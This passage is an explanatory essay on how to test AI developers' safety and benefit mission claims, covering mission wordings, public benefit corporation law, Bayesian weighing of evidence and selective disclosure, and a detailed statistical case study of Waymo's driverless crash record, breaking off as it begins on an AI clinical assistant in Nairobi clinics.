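# How to evaluate AI developers' claims that they meet their safety and benefit missions

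## What the missions promise and what could count as evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, are three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They make the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which businesses and the public use for tasks such as writing, programming and research. Each developer states a mission to build AI that is safe, beneficial to humanity, or both. A mission claim is a developer's statement that its work fulfils this mission. Developers make these claims in charters, on websites, in filings to regulators and in the documents they use to train their models.

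A mission claim is harder to check than a sales figure. Each mission is about a sentence long, and its main words can have several meanings. Much of what a company can cite, such as a growing number of users, would look the same if the company were failing at its mission.

### The current wordings

OpenAI's mission, according to its *About* page, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The page defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines it differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could take over most paid office work without being generally smarter than humans, and neither document includes a test for when AGI has arrived. Because the mission is about AGI, if today's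 ChatGPT is not AGI, the help it gives a student this year is at most a step towards the mission.

The word "safe" appears in the sentence after the mission, where OpenAI says that it is building "safe and beneficial AGI" and would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's principles before and after their April 2026 revision and found that both versions include the phrase about all of humanity, but only the older one explicitly mentions building AGI safely. Willison (2026) noticed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI's 2024 tax filing also gives the mission without mentioning safety. The same mission sentence heads the website of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company and runs programmes on curing diseases, resilience to AI's risks and civil society. The mission therefore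 covers both a philanthropy and a software business, and good results from the grants are not evidence about the software.

Anthropic words its mission in two ways. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the company says it exists to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the "long-term benefit of humanity". In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its model's values, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". They write that humanity need not get everything right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". This is close to a criterion, but only for failure, and an observer could apply it only after the fact. They also define "broadly safe" for Claude as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing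 AI. This definition is narrow, since a model could respect human oversight perfectly and still give someone bad medical advice.

The purpose in Anthropic's charter has changed once. Willison (2026) compared certificates of incorporation the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware. The 2021 certificate gave the purpose as AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later ones refer instead to the long-term benefit of humanity. The older wording at least named areas in which someone could look for improvement, while the newer wording means waiting longer to test whether the company has met its purpose.

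The shortest mission, on Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* page, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". "Responsibly" describes how the company works, and a company can work responsibly and still get a bad result.

"Humanity" is also ambiguous. If AI raised average incomes but several million people permanently lost their trade, humanity would have benefited as a whole, but not every person would have. OpenAI's "all of humanity" suggests every person, as does Google DeepMind's description of itself, on another page, as working to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". No large technology has ever literally benefited everyone, so the companies presumably mean something weaker, but they don't specify what. The mission statements also don't set a date.

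### What a public benefit corporation owes

The law may not fill these gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, according to a comparison of legal forms by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

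The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may look after employees or the public only so far as this also serves the stockholders financially, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn. The difference can be large in a takeover, because directors of a public benefit corporation have room to refuse a high offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk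 the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

The statute defines a "public benefit" as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on at least one category of people or interests other than stockholders. It sets no minimum amount of benefit and does not rank the interests that the board must balance. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so listing on an exchange would let far more stockholders sue. At least every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement with its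 objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about how well it did and an assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider certify it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

Directors also have a safe harbour, under which a balancing decision satisfies their duties if it was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Delaware Court of Chancery first applied this provision on July 29, 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of its directors approved a rescue that would let two existing investors raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a vote, but the company did not hold one. Stockholders with roughly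 30% sued, and the court dismissed the case. It held that these directors had no duty to seek only the best price for stockholders, and it read the "sound judgment" condition as ruling out little more than giving away the company's assets.

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a firm whose lawyers appear on the cover of Anthropic's share filing. Gibson Dunn is more cautious, noting that the plaintiffs had conceded a great deal and had not first asked for the company's records, and that a higher court may disagree. Oddly for a case about a public benefit corporation, the complaint was about price, and nobody asked the court whether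 the deal served the students.

A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. Since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority of stockholders to approve this. Elon Musk's AI company xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law in April 2023 and quietly ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It kept describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation for about another year.

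The legal form therefore allows a board to put the public first but rarely requires it to, so whether a board does is a question of fact. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, charges that the leading developers, whatever their structure, end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". This claim can be tested, but only once we know which part of the mission is at issue.

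### Four claims that need different evidence

Every mission claim combines several others: that the developer keeps its promises, that its systems are safe in use, that people are better off, and that the long-run transition to advanced AI goes better because of this developer.

Promises are the easiest to check, because an observer can compare the text with the record. Many are in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. But a company can do well on this measure by promising little, or by rewording a promise before it falls due. Some promises also depend on conditions that may never arise. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even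 chance of success within two years. The Charter names no one outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies.

Measuring safety in use requires counting harms and comparing the count with a baseline. Measuring benefit also requires a comparison, and a safe product may not be beneficial. A chatbot that refused every question, for example, would be very safe but would help nobody. Evidence for one of these claims also does not establish another. A developer that has kept all its promises and makes a product people like may still be speeding up a race that ends badly.

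That is why the claim about the transition needs its own evidence, and it is by far the hardest to test. The transition's outcome is still in the future, and it will happen only once, so nobody can count good and bad transitions the way an insurer counts crashes. The worst problem is that nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the product or the company. Even if everything has gone well by 2060, a historian could still argue that it went well in spite of OpenAI, and nobody could check by comparing it with a history without OpenAI.

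Askell and colleagues call Anthropic's decision to build a technology it thinks is dangerous a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. They are open about how much this depends on what would happen without Anthropic. If Anthropic's own models push its rivals to move faster, then powerful AI was not coming regardless, at least not at the same speed, and the bet is worse than it looks. OpenAI has a similar problem. In its Charter, it worries about a late "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" but also holds that it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

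Indirect evidence is still possible, because some steps in the arguments for these bets can be observed. Anthropic's company page *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among its values starting a "race to the top" in which developers must compete on safety. If that works, rivals should adopt safety practices after Anthropic does. Observers can check whether this happens, though rivals may also be responding to the same regulators, lawsuits and headlines as Anthropic. If Lévesque's charge is right, money will instead take priority over safety when the two conflict.

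### Terms for measuring

An invented example will serve for the vocabulary. A developer sells schools an AI reading tutor and says that it helps children.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | What a developer produces | The tutor gives 2 million lessons in a year |
| Outcome | What changes for people | Its pupils gain 6 points on a reading test |
| Impact | The part of that change which would not have happened without the developer | Similar pupils without the tutor gain 4 points, so at most 2 points are impact |
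| Exposure | The amount of use over which someone counts harms or benefits | The 2 million lessons, when a school counts harmful replies |
| Benchmark rate | The rate of harm or success in the alternative | Human tutors give harmful advice in 3 of every 100,000 lessons |
| Construct validity | Whether a measure captures the thing it is named after | Low, if the tutor only drills the test's question types |
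| Assurance | The confidence an outside check gives | High, if the auditor reads the raw lessons and may publish criticism |

Companies mostly report outputs, because they already have those numbers. Outcomes take more work to measure. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (OECD, 2002), a standard reference for evaluators of foreign aid, defines an outcome as the "likely or achieved" effects of outputs in the short and medium term, which means that a forecast counts. Someone checking a mission claim should look for evidence of effects that have already occurred.

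A developer's impact also depends on what would have happened without it. The 2 points in the table are the tutor's effect compared with having no tutor. If the schools would otherwise have bought a rival's product worth 1.5 points, the developer's own impact is half a point. A product can therefore help many people while its developer makes little difference. This matters because missions are about what the company contributes.

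Exposure matters most when the news is good. Say that the tutor has given 1,000 lessons without a single harmful reply. If its true rate of harm were 3 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of a clean record that long. So the clean record cannot comfortably rule out a rate a hundred times the human one in the table. (The benchmark rate, incidentally, has nothing to do with the "benchmarks" on which developers compare models. Those are standard sets of test questions, and they often raise problems of construct validity, since a high score on medical exam questions is some way from treating patients well.)

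How much assurance a check provides depends on the checker's access, independence and freedom to publish. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with its internal systems and staff. This solves much of the access problem but may make the evaluators less independent. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument, usually written by the developer, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It is useful to outsiders because they can look for weak steps in the argument.

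### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Diagnostic evidence is evidence that would probably have looked different if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Odds of 1 to 1 equal a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 equal 4/5, or 80%.

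In the reading tutor example, with all numbers invented, an analyst has no idea whether the tutor makes children better readers and starts at even odds. The developer then announces that revenue has doubled. The analyst thinks schools buy the tutor because it costs less than staff, and so puts the chance of doubling at 70% whether or not the tutor works. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the analyst's belief that the tutor works stays at 50%. It would also stay there if revenue had grown tenfold, as long as that growth was equally likely either way.

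Next, an outside team runs a successful trial. Trials of this design succeed 80% of the time if the benefit is real and 20% of the time if it is not. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, and belief rises to 80%. Had the trial failed, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.8, and belief would have dropped to 20%. The success supports the claim only because a failure would have counted against it.

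The final estimate depends on the starting one, so a sceptic who began at 10% would end up at about 31% after the same successful trial. A second, independent success would raise the first analyst's estimate from 80% to 94%, but a second newspaper story about the first trial should not change it.

The ratio for revenue can differ from 1. If parents pay for the tutor themselves and renew only when they see progress, revenue might be 70% likely to double if the tutor works and 50% likely if it does not, which would raise belief that it works from 50% to 58%. For the claim about the transition, people disagree even about whether revenue counts for or against it. Askell and colleagues hold that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Someone who thinks the main danger is a race would count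 the same revenue as evidence against the claim. Bayes' rule does not settle this dispute, which is about the two probabilities that go into the ratio.

Costly choices tend to have better likelihood ratios than growth does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a company like Anthropic comes when public benefit becomes expensive. As an invented example, suppose a developer that puts its mission first has a 30% chance of holding back a profitable product over a safety worry in a given year, and one that puts profit first has a 10% chance. Seeing a developer hold a product back gives a ratio of 3 and raises belief that it puts its mission first from 50% to 75%. A year without such a choice lowers that belief only from 50% to about 44%, because most years pass without one under either kind of management. These percentages describe belief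 about the developer's priorities, not whether holding the product back benefited anyone.

### Results that a company chose to publish

All this assumes that the analyst sees the evidence whether or not it favors the company. Often the company decides what to release. Selective disclosure means publishing the results that look good and withholding the rest, and it makes even accurate results weaker evidence.

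Suppose that the tutor's developer privately runs five small trials, each with the same chance of success as before (80% if the benefit is real and 20% if it is not), and publishes one that succeeded. At least one success is almost certain if the benefit is real, but the chance is still 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if it is not. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4 to about 1.5, and a reader who knew of all five trials should raise their confidence that the benefit is real from 50% to only about 60%. With ten trials, it should rise to only 53%. This is true even if the published trial was flawless. A company weakens the evidence in the same way if it measures ten outcomes in a single trial and reports only the one that improved.

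A favourable result that a company chose to publish is weaker evidence than the same result from a study it had committed to publish, because readers usually don't know how many trials there were. To make that commitment, the company must announce the study, the measure and the reporting date before anyone has seen the data. The law on public benefit corporations does not require this. The board must disclose its standards in a statement every two years, but the statute lets it choose them after learning which ones make the company look good. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic makes a looser promise to be open about how the model's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for instance in the reports (system cards) it publishes about its models. A promise to report bad news is more useful when outsiders know the full list of tests.

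When a developer announces a study beforehand, a failure to report results also becomes evidence. If the tutor's developer had announced a single trial and would publish only a success, hearing nothing by the promised date would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8. Belief should then fall from 50% to 20%, just as if the company had published the failure.

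## Waymo's crash record over 220 million driverless miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in a growing number of US cities. It began as Google's self-driving car project and, like Google, belongs to Alphabet. Waymo claims that, on the streets where its cars operate, they are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be over the same distance. This claim is much narrower than the AI developers' missions, but it is probably the best measured claim that an AI system is safe in use at scale.

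Waymo publishes its crash figures on its Safety Impact hub, a web page that it updates about every three months. Through March 2026, Waymo counted 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or worse injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The latest release runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles. It shows a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes and the same 82% reduction in airbag crashes.

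### How the comparison works

Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each. Most of the work is making the two sets of figures comparable.

Waymo's exposure is its "rider-only" mileage, meaning miles with no human driver in the car and often no rider either. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of these miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million.

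The crash data come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies with automated vehicles to report their crashes, including every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It publishes the report numbers so outsiders can look up each case.

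Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company's data cover only its own car in a collision and the human rate has to use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the first number makes it look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

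Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for location because dense districts have more crashes. It weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. The resulting benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Without an adjustment like this, a fleet could improve its record by moving to quieter streets. Waymo does not adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

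The hub's main outcomes are crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or worse. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash only if an officer recorded someone as incapacitated or killed. Waymo raises the count of injury crashes for human drivers because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It does not adjust the human counts for airbag or serious crashes.

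### What the counts come to

The hub's headline figure is a percentage, but readers can easily calculate the crash counts behind it. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.8% before rounding. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives about 58 crashes expected from human drivers, which leaves 3 for Waymo. The same calculation works for the other outcomes.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction | 95% interval |
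| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If Waymo's true crash rate would produce μ serious crashes on average over this distance, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

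P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The upper limit for μ is 8.77, the value at which three or fewer crashes would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.62, the value at which three or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human one, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The March data, with 3 crashes against about 50 expected, give a reduction of 83% to 99%.

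These intervals account only for chance and assume the benchmark is exactly right. Even so, they show that chance cannot explain the gap and that three crashes are too few to support a figure as precise as "95%". City figures are even less certain. For Atlanta, the hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Waymo (2026) put the expected number there through March at roughly 1.2, so an average human driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

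In the release through December 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes over 170.7 million miles, a 92% reduction, which also works out to three crashes. The rise from 92% to 95% therefore reflects additional miles without another serious crash recorded on the hub. Careful driving, luck or delayed police reports could explain this. If Waymo has not obtained a police report by the time it publishes, it marks the case "unknown", so the newest serious crashes are the most likely to be missing from the count.

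One possible example is in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces a federal report from June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, in the Phoenix area, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The hub's Phoenix figures imply one serious crash in both the March and June releases, so this one had apparently not been counted. The police may have graded the injury as less serious, or their report may not have arrived. If three such cases were missing, the total would be 6 and the reduction would still be large, at 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%.

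Waymo went further in a September 2026 statement, calling the data "unequivocal" and saying that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The 841 is the number of crashes avoided in the last row of the table, counting one injured person per crash. It is an estimate of impact, and "at least" is too strong. Without the 32% correction for crashes that humans don't report, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, the reduction would fall to 74%, and the number of crashes avoided would fall to 513. The figure also assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile by an average human driver, when some riders would have taken a bus or stayed at home. Even so, at these rates, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes went up.

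### Deaths

Road deaths are so rare that 220 million miles is too little driving to estimate their rate precisely. By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in N miles, the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is about 3/N, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 220 million miles, that is about 1.4 per 100 million miles. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would not have ruled out a rate slightly above that.

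By June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes in the hub's five cities. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on robot accidents. In September 2025 a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle struck its rear corner, according to the company's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the next lane, was hit by another car and died in hospital. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the hub's period and outside its five cities. A car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In all three accounts, another vehicle started the crash.

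The national average is also the wrong benchmark for these cases because it includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas the hub's method would count vehicles in fatal crashes. A closer benchmark comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. In the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, the study found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, compared with Waymo's 2.

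An average human fleet would do that well about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate, so the data suggest that Waymo's rate is lower but don't establish it. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. If its rate stays at a third of the human rate, it would need about 410 million miles, which it should pass in early 2027 at its current pace.

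### Waymo chose the benchmark

The most natural concern about the hub is that Waymo designed the evaluation of its own safety. Waymo responds that its methods have appeared in journals and that anyone can recalculate the results from its files. This guards against false arithmetic, but a reader could reproduce the results and still object to the choices Waymo made in calculating them.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and read the crash descriptions. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and "maybe" counted as "yes". Of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos, 64 qualified. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than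 the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The researchers' judgement of which crashes were too minor to report could have favoured Waymo, but their data on police involvement provide a check. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes they judged too minor, 42% of those they were unsure about and 68% of the rest. Those shares cover all companies, but applied to Waymo they imply roughly 83 crashes with police involvement, or 59% fewer than human drivers. Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers whichever crashes one counts as reportable, though the size of its lead varies.

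The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 crashes with any injury per million miles, while the IIHS estimate is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. Most of the rest is presumably because Waymo weights its estimate towards the dense streets its taxis serve, while the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Against a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's 90% reduction would shrink to about 64%. Waymo's weighting seems fairer for a fleet that drives downtown, but a company with weaker results could go from looking worse than human drivers to looking better by making a similar choice.

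The IIHS study is mostly independent of Waymo. However, its mileage data come from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Teoh and Kidd also wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

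Three other studies have closer ties to Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and sets out the method that the hub now follows. It passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and Teoh and colleagues call its results consistent with theirs. But it is Waymo's research on its own mileage, so although experts have scrutinized the method, the paper doesn't provide a second source of data.

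The insurance studies add different data. Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people file when they want the other side to pay. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they partly reflect who was to blame. In a peer-reviewed study covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In a larger study covering 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when the larger study compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment. Waymo published the larger study itself, and three of its six authors also wrote the 56.7-million-mile paper, so its data are more independent of that paper than its researchers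 are.

All these comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive human drivers. That is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing average drivers reduces crashes. The comparisons do not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average does not make a system "safe".

### Roads, helpers, software and empty cars

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human benchmark comes from the same counties and also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is fair within those limits, but it doesn't extend to freeways, snow or a new city. In the IIHS sample, Waymo did worst in Austin, where its rate was 3% above the human one. That rate was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, far too few to draw a conclusion from. The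 hub's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin across 21 million miles.

Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigation board. Waymo says that its agents give the car information in unusual situations and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. The crash record therefore covers the whole service, including its staff. It hardly matters to a pedestrian whether a person helped the car avoid a crash, but the record doesn't show how good the AI is alone, because the hub has no rate for cars without such help.

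The software changed many times during the count, so the total mixes old versions with new ones. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. That is true for serious crashes, but injury crashes are common enough to allow a rough check. Waymo's March data release implies 156 injury crashes and its June release 183, an increase of 27 over 50.7 million miles. That is 0.53 per million miles, down from 0.71 for all the miles before. Through June, newer software on a larger fleet had not made the record worse, though this doesn't guarantee that the next update will be as safe.

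Part of the injury reduction has nothing to do with driving skill, because Waymos often travel empty and an empty car has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample. Of the crashes with empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. This is a good answer, and a reason to trust the airbag figure more than the injury figure.

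Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. According to the hub, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, a 96% reduction. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, which made up almost half of its injury crashes. In most of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. Waymo could still be partly at fault in such a crash if its car braked for no visible reason, and the review found a couple of possible cases of that. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which are the only public account of most of the crashes.

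### What a crash count leaves out

The most spectacular crash in that review is probably not counted on the hub. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The hub leaves out crashes like this one, in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records would not list such a vehicle either. The rule applies equally to Waymo and human drivers, but it favors Waymo because its typical mistake, stopping in the wrong place, can cause crashes that don't involve contact with its own car.

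Crash data omits dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. It reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026 into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software. In June 2026, Waymo issued another recall, covering nearly 4,000 robotaxis, because cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

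Human drivers also pass school buses, and Waymo's total injury record already includes any harm its cars have caused by doing so. But an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide a fault that matters in one rare situation, and the first harm from passing a school bus could be a child's death. Regulators therefore need the incident reports as well as the injury rate. Safety advocates have also called the company's data incomplete, and Hawkins (2026) notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that blocked ambulances and intersections rarely appear in federal reports. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance by four minutes, any harm to the patient would appear only in hospital records, if anywhere.

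The Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent, but cars that share software, unlike human drivers, can all make the same mistake at once. In April 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a Chinese service, suddenly stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes apparently followed. Apollo Go had logged over 118 million driverless miles by February. Even a crash-free record over that many miles, with a carefully computed interval, would not have ruled out such a failure.

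### What made the test possible

This test is possible for Waymo because a mile is a clear unit of exposure, the law requires crash reports, and a century of human driving provides a benchmark. If any of these were missing, no one could check the 95% figure.

Mandatory reporting limits the selective disclosure that weakens most company evidence, since Waymo cannot leave an injury crash out of the count without breaking a federal order. NHTSA has enforced that order. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order because Cruise had not fully reported the crash. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, but only for some types of crash. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that no human benchmark has the same rule, so the company stopped comparing crashes with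 any property damage. Its comparisons of more severe crashes were unaffected.

However, the order requires companies to report crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while its competitors publish little or none. Tesla reported no injury crashes for its robotaxis from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it redacts almost everything important in its reports. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether zero is a good record. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, and they ask regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and location.

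General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini lack most of this. Their developers can count conversations, but a conversation is a poor unit of risk because a request for a pasta recipe counts the same as a message from someone in despair. Unlike a crash, which happens at a known place and time, harm from a chatbot may occur weeks later and without the developer's knowledge. No US order requires developers to report each injury to which a chatbot may have contributed, so published rates, such as OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in distress, depend on what a company decides to measure and release.

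A government could fix the reporting with an order like NHTSA's that also requires usage figures. Finding a benchmark is harder. The alternative to a driverless taxi is a human driver, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or gone back to sleep, and nobody records how often each of those has a bad outcome.

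## Clinics in Nairobi and AlphaFold, where benefit was measured against a comparison group

When no benchmark exists, researchers can make one by giving a tool to some people and not to others. Two teams have done this in Nairobi with an AI assistant for clinicians that runs on an OpenAI model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was harder to test because the company gave it to every biologist at once. Researchers had to find a comparison group afterwards. Both projects are about benefit, which crash counts like Waymo's measure only in terms of harm avoided.

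### An assistant that checks the notes

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, with about 400,000 patient visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit and returns a coloured signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

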